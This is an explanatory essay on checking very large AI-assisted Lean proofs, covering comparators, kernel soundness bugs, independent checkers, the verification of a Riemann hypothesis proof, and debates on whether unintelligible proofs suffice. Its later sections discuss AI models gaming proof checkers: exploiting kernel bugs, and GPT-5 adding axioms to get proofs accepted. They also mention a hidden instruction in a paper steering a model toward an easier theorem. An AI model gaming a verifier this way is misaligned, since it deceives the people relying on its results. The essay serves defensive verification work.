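Kim Morrison proposed a way to address mismatches between the formal statement and the written claim in projects like Eric Vergo's, which came up in the thread that Buzzard started. The main theorem's statement would go in a file that imports only Mathlib, and the proof would go in a second file that can import any other code. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the first file could be as short as Buzzard's example with the missing conditions added.

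Restricting the statement's file to Mathlib imports matters as much as separating it from the proof. The Lean community warns that Lean's syntax is flexible enough for a project to redefine the natural numbers or basic operations such as addition, and then prove something that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't. If the statement's file imports only Mathlib, nothing elsewhere in the project can change what its symbols mean. The reader has to check only the definitions in that file and can rely on Mathlib's reviewers for the rest. A comparator can then confirm that the theorem in the proof file is the one stated in the first file.

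The proposal works best for results like OpenAI's on the zeta function, where a reader has only nine lines to check and people have already reviewed the definition. The classification of finite simple groups can't meet the condition yet, because most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib. The 5,600 lines of definitions could go in the statement's file, but somebody would then have to read them all. Proving well-known facts about each group from its definition, such as how many elements it has, would also catch many errors, but it wouldn't show that none were left.

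A more lasting solution is to add the missing definitions to Mathlib, though that takes time. Joseph Myers, another participant in the thread, argued against leaving this work to AI systems. He said that people who struggled with awkward definitions would realise the definitions needed changing, but a model might write 1,000 proofs from them without reporting the problem.

Morrison's arrangement makes a mismatch easy to see, but a person still has to check for one. The Lean code that Buzzard examined for the Lech paper is in a folder called "ComparatorChallenges", so OpenAI seems to have separated the statement from the proof similarly. Anyone who knew the subject could open that file and see that it stated Corollary 5.4 instead of the conjecture.

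## Checking a formal proof too long to read: the Riemann hypothesis

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on November 20, 2026 is about 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take about eight years. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already agreed on the formal statement, so software could do most of the remaining checking. People still had to make sure that the code compiled, that it proved the agreed statement, and that the programs checking it did not accept false proofs.

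### Compiling the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Lean has to compile code into proof objects before its kernel can check them. Anyone with a laptop can compile a short proof, but Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13.4 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib.

Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at the code. He writes on Xena that he first put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do. Lean code can run commands while it compiles, so AI-written code could in theory delete a user's files. His machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

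The code did compile, but according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, even on the borrowed machine. The proof follows a 1995 account of the original argument and works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. Other mathematicians had already formalised a proof for regular primes, a class that includes every odd prime below 37, so the two proofs together cover all odd primes.

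Buzzard wrote that mathematicians learned essentially nothing about the theorem from the work, since he had already been 99.9% sure that the proof was right. For him it mainly showed what AI systems can now formalise. It also showed how few people could check such a large result. One person had compiled it, on a machine that belonged to Anthropic, the company whose work he was checking. Nobody suspects that Anthropic tampered with the machine, but if mathematicians did not already believe the theorem, they would want several people to compile the code on their own computers.

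They would also want more than a successful compile. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a post from a software security company, shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The fault was in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of text, not in the kernel. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version used to compile Alpöge's proof. A clean compile could not have ruled out such a trick, so they also had to check the proof outside the program that compiled it.

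### How a comparator works

Code can also compile without any bug and still prove the wrong theorem. Here is a very short example:

```
import Mathlib

notation "RiemannHypothesis" => True

theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
```

The `notation` line makes Lean parse the word `RiemannHypothesis` as `True`, which is trivial to prove. Lean correctly accepts the proof, and the output of `#print axioms` shows nothing suspicious. The trick is obvious here, but in a large project the `notation` line could be in any of the thousands of files that the final file imports.

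A comparator rules out this substitution. The user supplies a "challenge" file, which contains the theorem's statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, and a "solution" file, which contains the same theorem with its proof. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the tool then does the following:

1. It compiles each file in a sandbox and exports the result. The export lists the definitions, theorems and proofs in the kernel's own language, with no notation left to interpret.
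2. It checks that the theorem's statement is the same in both exports, along with every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly. In the example, the challenge has Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis and the solution has `True`, so the comparison fails.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the user has allowed.
4. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through a second checker.

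The export also contains no executable code, only data for a checker to read, so malicious code in the original files can't interfere with the final check.

The user still has to trust the challenge file, the sandbox and the kernel. The user also mustn't have compiled the solution outside the sandbox beforehand, because doing so could have altered the challenge file. Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in. For example, a challenge might ask for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, in the hope of getting either "true" or "false". The comparator would also accept the Riemann hypothesis itself, since it is equivalent to itself, so someone has to read the answers to such challenges.

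The Lean Language Reference recommends using a comparator whenever a proof might be malicious, a category that includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. This precaution does not imply that the models intend to cheat. A model that tries thousands of ways to get a proof accepted could find a loophole without anyone having planned it.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A comparator that uses a faulty kernel can still approve a false proof. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The Lean developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

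The bug concerned inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by another list. The definition of a nested inductive type uses the type itself inside another type, as when a tree is defined as an item together with a list of smaller trees.

To check a nested type, the kernel translates it into simpler ones. If the definition included a parameter that none of its parts used, the translation dropped that parameter before the kernel had checked that it made sense. The false proof used a meaningless expression as that parameter and derived a contradiction from it. Ordinary Lean code couldn't do this, because another part of Lean checks such expressions before they reach the kernel. The false proof avoided that check by using a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

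The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug could be exploited even with a comparator. The export preserved the bad definition, and the same faulty kernel then checked it. Comparators were safe from another bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and the developers had fixed the week before. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) says that exploiting that bug required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, which the export prevents.

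### Does a second kernel help?

Users can guard against kernel bugs by checking the exported proof with an independently written kernel. The main one for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. But a week-old version of nanoda had also accepted the Collatz "disproof".

de Moura found that two unrelated bugs were responsible. nanoda did check the parameter that Lean's kernel had skipped, but it failed to check a type name elsewhere. Jeremy Chen had reported that mistake, and a fix had come out a week before the Lean bug was reported. The meaningless expression in the false proof happened to be one that the old nanoda would accept. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that his model had seen the report about nanoda.

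In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) treats the episode as a reason to doubt second checkers altogether. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that the original kernel had accepted. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere and finding that it won't start when the first one breaks down. He would prefer a much smaller kernel. Isabelle constructs inductive types from a few basic principles outside its kernel, so a mistake in that construction can't produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has inductive types built in, so it contains more code that could be wrong.

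Two days later de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This is close to a counterexample to Paulson's statement about past experience, but the statement may still hold because these were deliberate tests, not false theorems that someone had presented as real. The tests do show that a second kernel can catch what the first one misses. The Collatz proof needed two different bugs to get past both kernels, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

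Paulson's case for a smaller kernel is stronger, and it doesn't conflict with using several checkers. The benefit of another checker also depends on who wrote it and how. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied the kernel's handling of inductive types, so checking a proof with both would have added no protection against that bug.

### con-leche, a checker with its own proof

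Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted a checker that was proven never to accept a false theorem. Mario Carneiro had been working on such a proof for lean4lean for years but had not finished it. On July 30, Breitner asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

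A single proof covers everything his next checker, con-leche, will ever accept, so the checker doesn't need to justify every step. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The proof shows how to translate whatever con-leche accepts into ordinary sets. Roughly, each Lean type becomes a set, and each object of that type becomes a member of the set. Statements are types too, and a false statement such as 0 = 1 becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of 0 = 1, that proof would become a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

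This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz "disproof", and it does so at no cost in speed. con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But the guarantee depends on other things:

- **Set theory.** The proof assumes that the set theory it uses is free of contradictions. Nearly all mathematicians make a similar assumption, although translating Lean's logic takes slightly more than the usual axioms. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 result that translates a logic of this kind into standard set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets.
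- **Lean's official kernel.** It checked the proof about con-leche, so the argument is partly circular. A kernel bug could in principle have let a false proof about con-leche through. For that to matter, con-leche would also need a flaw of its own, and a later false proof would have to exploit it.
- **The compiler and runtime.** con-leche is written in Lean, and a bug in the software that turns it into a running program could make it behave differently from the version in the proof.

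To reduce the last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so running both programs gives much better protection than running either one alone.

The proof also doesn't guarantee that con-leche will accept every valid proof. It can decline one that uses a feature it doesn't support, which is inconvenient but safe.

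Since October 2026, Lean has come with the proof checkers nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and a single command, `lake check --paranoid`, runs them all. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory has been corrupted, instead of returning a wrong answer. When Alpöge announced his proof five weeks later, most of the tools needed to check it were already available, though new.

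### The first day of checking

Alpöge released the proof as a 14-part archive containing 175,187 Lean files. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, started compiling it the same day and published his progress. The table lists the checks that had finished by that evening, as reported by Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

| Check on November 20 | Finished (UTC) | Result |
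|---|---|---|
| Compiling every file | 16:43 | No errors |
| Running every compiled file through Lean's kernel again | About 18:17 | No rejections |
| nanoda on the exported proof | 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 threads | Accepted |
| con-leche on the exported proof | 21:19, after just over 3 minutes on 64 threads | Accepted |
| con-leche's comparison of the statements | 21:19 | All five theorems matched |
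| lean4lean on every compiled file | About 21:55 | Accepted |

Sutherland also listed the axioms behind the five main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones. He confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files in his build were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. The formal statement uses Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, so a doctored copy of Mathlib could have changed what the statement meant.

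The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean couldn't check the proof because it contained one kind of inductive type that they didn't support. A newer version of con-leche supported that type and accepted the proof. lean4lean at first failed to check five files that contained long calculations, but accepted them after Sutherland raised its step limit. When he updated the page at 22:05, Lean's own kernels were still checking the exported proof, since they can use only one thread. The official comparator had matched the statements and checked the axioms, but was still waiting for the kernels to finish.

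Sutherland published the exported proof so that others could check it without compiling anything. The file is 7.7 gigabytes compressed and about 62 unpacked. con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory to check it and the comparator about 100, which is more than an ordinary laptop has but which a university department could easily provide. He also published the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Anyone who compiled Alpöge's code independently could export the proof and compare hashes to see whether they had exactly the same file.

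Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, started again from Alpöge's archive, using his university's servers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that by November 21 he had compiled every file, listed the axioms, run all the files through Lean's kernel again and used nanoda to check the roughly 1.5 million declarations (definitions, theorems and so on) that the main theorems depend on. None of these checks found an error. He also scanned the source code for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption.

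Both men ran their checks with Claude Code, so a Claude model helped check a proof that Claude had helped write. The verdicts came from the checking programs. Claude's involvement would have been a serious weakness if the men had asked for its opinion of the proof instead. Both men published enough for others to repeat the work, and by the time of the joint statement dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same exported file.

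### What the community certified

The joint statement, endorsed by the Lean FRO, appeared on November 21. It certifies that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct" and answers Buzzard's four questions. The Lean and Mathlib communities had isolated the statement of the hypothesis in a file that imports only Mathlib, and two tools, the comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. By then, con-ron and several third-party checkers written in different programming languages had also checked the proof.

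Readers who know Lean can judge the statement for themselves. Mathlib's definition is equivalent to this:

```
∀ z : ℂ, z ≠ 1 → (∀ n : ℕ, z ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → riemannZeta z = 0 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

This says that if the zeta function equals zero at a complex number z, and z is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of z is 1/2. The trivial zeros start at −2 because n can be 0. In ordinary mathematics the zeta function has no value at z = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition long before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

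The code also proves four other theorems, including the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are variations on the zeta function. The zeta function adds up 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and a typical Dirichlet L-function adds up 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. This one helps mathematicians compare how many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 with how many leave a remainder of 3. The generalised hypothesis is that every zero of these functions with real part strictly between 0 and 1 also has real part 1/2.

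The checkers accepted the proofs of all five theorems, and the comparisons matched all five statements, but the joint statement certifies only the Riemann hypothesis. It gives no reason, but a relevant difference is that the project takes the Riemann hypothesis from Mathlib and defines the other four statements in a file of its own, as pengowray shows in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the code. Someone therefore has to read those four statements and decide whether they mean what they should. Rubinstein has published an explanation of why they do. The generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions is thus as well checked by machine as the original, but people have scrutinised its formal wording much less.

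Mathematicians sometimes also use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for larger families of functions, which the Lean code doesn't cover. The code also doesn't cover the extended Riemann hypothesis, which concerns zeta functions for number systems other than the ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge (2026) says in his announcement only that he expects his method to prove the extended hypothesis too, with more time.

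### The shorter proof

Alpöge predicted that other people would greatly simplify the argument, probably right away. On November 25, five days after his announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version they had written with Claude. It comes in two editions: a compact one of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and one of about 300,000 lines meant to be easier to read. It proves the same five theorems, stated identically.

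Rubinstein checked the compact edition and finished the next day. All 794 files compiled, the theorems used only the three standard axioms, and the comparator confirmed the five statements. It then ran six kernels (Lean's ordinary one, the version that guards against corrupted memory, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron), and all of them accepted the proof. The whole run took five hours. Waterloo's servers don't allow the comparator's sandbox, so Rubinstein ran the comparator without it, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on.

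The shorter version was much easier to compile and search for tricks. The time needed to check it may not have fallen in proportion to its length, because one short tactic can produce a very long proof object. Reading it at one line every five seconds would take about 13 working days, so a determined specialist could look at every line, but might not understand the proof.

Other projects are growing faster than anyone is shortening them. In October de Moura mentioned a repository of more than 50 million lines, for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, and proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. He said the current way of using external checkers does not scale to this size. The developers plan to use a more compact format for exported proofs and to let checkers recheck only what has changed. Until they do, people may have to accept some very large proofs with fewer checks than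 the Riemann hypothesis proof received.

### Could an AI have exploited a bug?

A reader who knows the Collatz episode might reasonably ask whether Claude found a bug in Lean instead of proving the Riemann hypothesis. A model working in a loop with Lean succeeds when Lean accepts its code, so an exploit would count as a success too. Models are also good at finding such bugs. Hulin, Selsam and Trail of Bits all used AI systems to find theirs.

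Breitner considers the worry theoretical. The only cases he has seen of an agent seeming to exploit a Lean bug without being asked were staged as publicity stunts. He is well placed to hear about real ones, since he reviews changes to the kernel and hears from people who find faults in it. But his evidence is limited, because a successful exploit would look like an ordinary proof until someone rechecked it, and people don't recheck most AI-written proofs with several kernels. Models have also taken cruder shortcuts without being asked, as when GPT-5 added axioms to get proofs accepted, so it would be unwise to assume they won't exploit a Lean bug.

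Nobody has to read the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis to check it. An exploit would have had to get past Lean's kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche, working only from a file of inert data. The Collatz "disproof" got past two kernels by combining two bugs, one of which already had a fix. Gopinathan could reduce it to a small proof of a contradiction, which shows that an exploit needs little code. A model that had found such a contradiction could have used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. It might have added millions more to disguise the exploit, but the exploit would then also have had to remain in the much shorter version and get past the six kernels that accepted it.

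A sceptic could still object that Claude wrote con-leche, the proof about con-leche and much of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But Breitner's supervision and the check by Lean's kernel make it hard to see how Claude could have planted a flaw for later use. The case for the Riemann hypothesis proof also doesn't depend on con-leche, because Bailey's nanoda accepted both versions.

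## Whether a correct proof that nobody understands is enough

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed only as Lean code when he released it, and nobody, including Alpöge, could explain all of it. Software soon confirmed that the theorem is true. Mathematicians still disagree about whether that is enough, because many of them want a proof to show why a theorem is true and to give them ideas they can use elsewhere.

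People can understand a proof to different degrees. On the day of the announcement, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three new results by Alpöge and his collaborators, starting with the most "digested". All three relied heavily on AI and came with Lean proofs, so Tao was not ranking them by how likely they were to be correct.

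| Result | What people could read on November 20 |
|---|---|
| A smooth flow of a fluid without viscosity (internal friction) can break down in a finite time, with no outside force | A human-readable proof |
| The same for a fluid with viscosity, which removes the outside force from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result | A paper with a broadly clear strategy, but not yet a properly written proof |
| The generalised Riemann hypothesis | Lean code only |

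For the second result, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Experts had thought this approach might work, so they can tell what each part of the paper is for, even though the details need rewriting. Tao could say only that the strategy of the Riemann proof appeared to use modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a network of links between number theory and the study of symmetry.

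### Thurston's argument from understanding

People who consider such a proof incomplete often cite William Thurston, a geometer and Fields medallist, and his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Applied to formal proofs, his argument goes like this:

1. Mathematics makes progress when people understand it better. Proving theorems is one way to achieve this.
2. People gain understanding from a proof only if they can follow its ideas.
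3. A proof that nobody can follow therefore leaves the main work undone, even if software has confirmed it.

Thurston's example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s by having a computer check more than a thousand cases. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true.

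De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, make a similar argument about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp, explain to each other and use. The two usually came together because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the key ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. They conclude that OpenAI has supplied an answer but perhaps not a solution, and note that the Clay Mathematics Institute wanted a proof for understanding as well as certainty.

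Thurston wrote his essay about nearly the opposite problem, that of results announced without complete proofs. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised mathematicians for this, and one of their examples was Thurston's geometrisation theorem, about the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget Thurston was defending his own work, a great insight whose proof he never fully published. Experts could learn from his ideas but could not be sure the theorem was true. De Toffoli and Duede consider this problem at least as serious as an unintelligible formal proof.

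Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that understanding has many levels. They wrote that Thurston could learn enough through informal channels, but that he was a mathematician of extraordinary power and should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Other people may need a complete and reliable proof before they can understand a result at all.

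The first premise of the argument can also be disputed. In *As Thurston Says*, Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor compare Thurston's account with those of equally distinguished mathematicians who use computers in their work and describe mathematics very differently. Thurston's essay is evidence of what some mathematicians want from a proof, but it can't show that all mathematicians want the same thing, or should.

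Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further than Thurston's argument requires. They claim that a formally correct proof can fail to do what mathematicians need proofs to do, and that an incorrect proof can sometimes do it. The four-colour theorem supports the second claim. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof had a flaw that went unnoticed for 11 years, but Appel and Haken built on his method.

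Weatherall and Wolfson also discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought this would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent new methods and concepts while they search for proofs. A Lean proof provides more than Rav's oracle would, since it contains an argument that people can study. Thurston's argument therefore shows that there was still work to do on the Riemann proof when it appeared, but not that this work must remain undone.

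### What people learn from the search

In the November 2025 forum thread that Buzzard started, Tao argued that finding a proof gives people more than the final text. They try different strategies, compare their ideas with earlier work and learn from what fails. Most of the benefit goes to the researchers, who become more skilled, but some reaches readers through the order of an argument or a change in notation. He wrote that a machine-generated proof could pass every test and still lack this extra insight.

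Eric Vergo replied that a model can leave behind more than the final proof. When a model works with Lean, software can store every attempt, error message and change of strategy for people or other models to study later. He pointed out that mathematicians forget things and "chalkboards get erased". He acknowledged that nobody had yet built a mature system for extracting insights from such records.

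Tao agreed with much of this. He had been using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better solutions by repeatedly modifying programs. He had found its intermediate attempts valuable and in some ways more interesting than the final results. He suggested that researchers share their prompts and conversations as well as their proofs. Timothy Chow objected that a record of every failed approach would make an argument harder to understand, and Niels Voss compared sharing such a record to publishing one's entire search history.

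They object to making readers read the whole record, which an author can avoid by publishing it separately. A bigger problem for Vergo's reply is that companies often don't publish the record at all, as with most of OpenAI's October results. Stored attempts also can't replace the skill that researchers gain from making attempts themselves, which Tao considered the larger part of the benefit. A student might learn a lot from the record of a failed proof, but only by studying it.

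Tao later worried that a solution produced mainly by AI could discourage people from working on a problem's remaining questions. He gave the Navier–Stokes problem as an example on September 3, 2026, five days before OpenAI announced its result on it (Tao, 2026). Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well, and he didn't expect their methods to change radically if someone proved whether smooth flows can break down. He thought the problem was valuable mainly for the mathematics people would develop while solving it, and he feared that an AI-generated solution would spoil it as a source of further advances.

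The evidence on this is mixed so far. OpenAI's proof evidently did not end work on the subject, since Alpöge and Buckmaster obtained the stronger result, without an outside force, less than three months later. But they had reportedly been making progress before OpenAI's announcement, and they relied heavily on AI themselves. We can't infer from their success whether other mathematicians, or students choosing a field, will still want to work on the problem.

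### Can a language model's proof justify a theorem?

In 2025 the philosophers Tanswell and Berg went further, arguing in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that a proof written by a language model can never provide properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. They accept that such a proof can give people good reasons to believe a theorem. An expert's word can do that too, but being told that a theorem is true is not the same as having a proof.

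Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A language model learns from a finite number of examples, and any finite set of examples fits many different rules.
2. However well a model has done so far, it may therefore be using a concept that differs from the mathematicians' concept in some case that nobody has tested.
3. People share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely diverge in this way. Nobody has similar grounds for confidence about models.
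4. A model's good record therefore makes its next proof only probably correct.
5. Human checking can't reliably close this gap, because models make unpredictable mistakes and hide them in convincing prose.
6. A proof assistant can't close it either, because a language model has to translate the proof into formal language first, and may do so wrongly.

The first two steps adapt a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. He imagined an operation called "quus", which gives the same answers as addition for numbers up to the largest that people have used, and gives 5 for anything larger. If a model had learned quus instead of addition, it would pass every test anyone had set it. Tanswell and Berg need only claim that a model's past answers can't rule out that it has learned something like quus.

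They describe human checking with the term "reverse centaur", borrowed from the writer Cory Doctorow. A centaur is a person helped by a machine, like a chess player who trains with a computer. In a reverse centaur, the machine makes the decisions and the person watches for errors, which people do badly, especially when errors are rare. Checking could therefore get harder as models improve. Mathematicians also learn to check proofs by reading other people's work, which tends to contain familiar kinds of mistakes.

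First Proof's referees found AI-written proofs hard to check, which gives some support to the claim about human checking. But such proofs can still be checked. Dobriban spent weeks finding GPT-5 Pro's mistakes and ended up with a theorem he could justify himself. The proof then met the condition of transferability, discussed by Tanswell and Berg, which requires that an expert can become convinced of the theorem just by considering the steps. It no longer mattered where the steps had come from. Tanswell and Berg allow this in principle, but consider it "largely a mirage" for proofs of any considerable complexity.

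Their argument about proof assistants holds when someone asks a model to translate a written proof and takes Lean's acceptance as evidence that the written proof is right. Bastounis and colleagues showed that a model can silently repair an error while translating. The argument doesn't hold when the Lean code is itself the proof. If a model had learned quus instead of addition and used it in a step, Lean would still apply Mathlib's definition of addition and reject the step if it was wrong. The model's misunderstandings could remain only in the formal statement and its definitions, which people can write or check themselves.

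Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer making nearly this point about "theorems we have already stated", but their reply is mostly about translation. They also worry that an author could hide an instruction in a paper for the model to formalise an easier theorem. A comparator would catch that if people had agreed on the formal statement beforehand. They argue that a person would still have to read the long formal proof to make sure nothing strange had happened, which would bring back the problem of human vigilance. For the Riemann hypothesis, several independently written programs did this checking.

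The software or hardware could still have gone wrong, a risk mathematicians have lived with since the proof of the four-colour theorem. Tanswell and Berg discuss most of the cases in this table.

| Result | Can one expert follow all of it? | What could still make it wrong | Accepted as proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | No | A fault in software or hardware | Yes |
| A standard Sudoku needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution | No | A fault in software or hardware | Yes |
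| Classification of finite simple groups, as written by people | No | A serious human error somewhere in thousands of pages | Yes |
| A number is prime because it passed 50 rounds of the Miller–Rabin test | Yes | Bad luck, even if the computer works perfectly | No |
| Riemann hypothesis, in Lean | No | A fault in software or hardware | Yes |

The Miller–Rabin test uses randomly chosen numbers to look for evidence that a given number is not prime. A number that isn't prime passes each round at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing 50 rounds is less than 1 in 10³⁰. A computer fault may well be more likely than that. Mathematicians still don't call passing the test a proof that the number is prime, because a number that isn't prime can pass even when everything works as intended, whereas a computer-assisted proof can be wrong only if something didn't.

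As Tanswell and Berg say, an unchecked proof from a reliable model is like the Miller–Rabin test. A proof that Lean has accepted is more like the four-colour theorem, a comparison they also make. If a Lean-accepted proof doesn't give properly mathematical justification, then the four-colour theorem and the Sudoku result lack it too, and the objection is to computers in general rather than to language models. Philosophers have debated that objection since the 1970s, while mathematicians have mostly accepted the theorems. Tanswell and Berg are more convincing when they conclude that handing proofs over to models also threatens understanding, since no amount of checking provides it.

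### Correct code that nobody can build on

Even people who care only about formal proofs may want more than correctness. Suppose one project proves in Lean that the square root of 2 is irrational, by a calculation that works only for 2, and another proves the same for the square root of every prime. Both proofs are correct, but only the second helps someone who needs the result for the square root of 3. Definitions matter even more, because if two projects define the same kind of object separately, a theorem about one version doesn't apply to the other until somebody proves the definitions equivalent.

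David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that unintelligible proofs are not "accretive", meaning that they don't add to the mathematics that others can build on. His example is a theorem he considers his second-best result, which was shockingly easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The definitions were the real innovation, and they ended up in a 700-page book. In his view, mathematicians have rewarded theorems because proving a hard one used to be good evidence that someone had found new concepts, but an AI system can now prove the theorem without supplying the concepts.

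Bessis borrows the word "canonization" from the mathematician Alex Kontorovich for turning a one-off formal proof into general, reusable library code. This can change the definitions and sometimes the theorem's statement. In Buzzard's thread, Joseph Myers said that people who build part of Mathlib also develop a shared understanding of why its definitions are the way they are, and asked how they could use AI on a large scale without losing that understanding.

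The dispute became heated in early 2026 over Maryna Viazovska's theorems on the densest way to pack equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. A team had spent years formalising the 8-dimensional result when the startup Math, Inc. announced that its AI system had finished the formalisation. The 24-dimensional formalisation followed in March and, according to Hales, ran to about 500,000 lines before being pruned to about 200,000. Bessis quotes formalisation expert Patrick Massot, who predicted that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland", because whoever finishes first gets the credit and nobody has a reason to clean up afterwards.

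*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original team carried on with the 8-dimensional result and tried to tidy the company's code, but found this more trouble than it was worth. They threw the code away and did the work properly, still with plenty of help from AI. This supports Bessis's claim that the code was a poor foundation, but counts against Massot's prediction, since the team did not abandon the project. Buzzard likewise kept working on his own formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem after Anthropic finished first.

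Avigad and colleagues argue that a bad formalisation of known results is worse than none. Nobody seriously doubted these theorems, so formal versions are valuable only for what people can do with them. Code with poor definitions goes unused, and a large, badly run project could use up money and discourage people from doing the work well. The discouragement is a prediction, and the two cases above suggest that experts, at least, are not easily put off, though a student looking for a first project might be.

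The argument also applies only to known results. Avigad and colleagues accept that the Lean check was important for Navier–Stokes, because most of the written proof was incomprehensible and mathematicians had no other good reason to believe it. They object to how companies publish, not to AI writing proofs, and they praise OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the zeta function, which contributed to understanding and which other mathematicians went on to use.

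One compromise is to keep two libraries. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman describes a proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin for a library called "merely true", which would accept AI-generated mathematics as long as Lean had checked it. Contributors wouldn't have to avoid duplication, prove things in general form or write documentation. This would spare Mathlib's reviewers a lot of work. Bessis expects something similar to happen anyway and calls the second library "Mathslop".

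A separate library would let people look up whether a theorem is true, but somebody would still have to reconcile its definitions before combining results. Some developers recognise this, including Meta (2026), whose slides about its 26 formalised textbooks list turning the code into reusable, Mathlib-style infrastructure as a next step. The task could become enormous. Hales describes a project launched in September 2026 to translate all known mathematics into formal code. Its founder asks people to imagine the next trillion lines, which would be about 400,000 times the length of Mathlib.

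### The case for results

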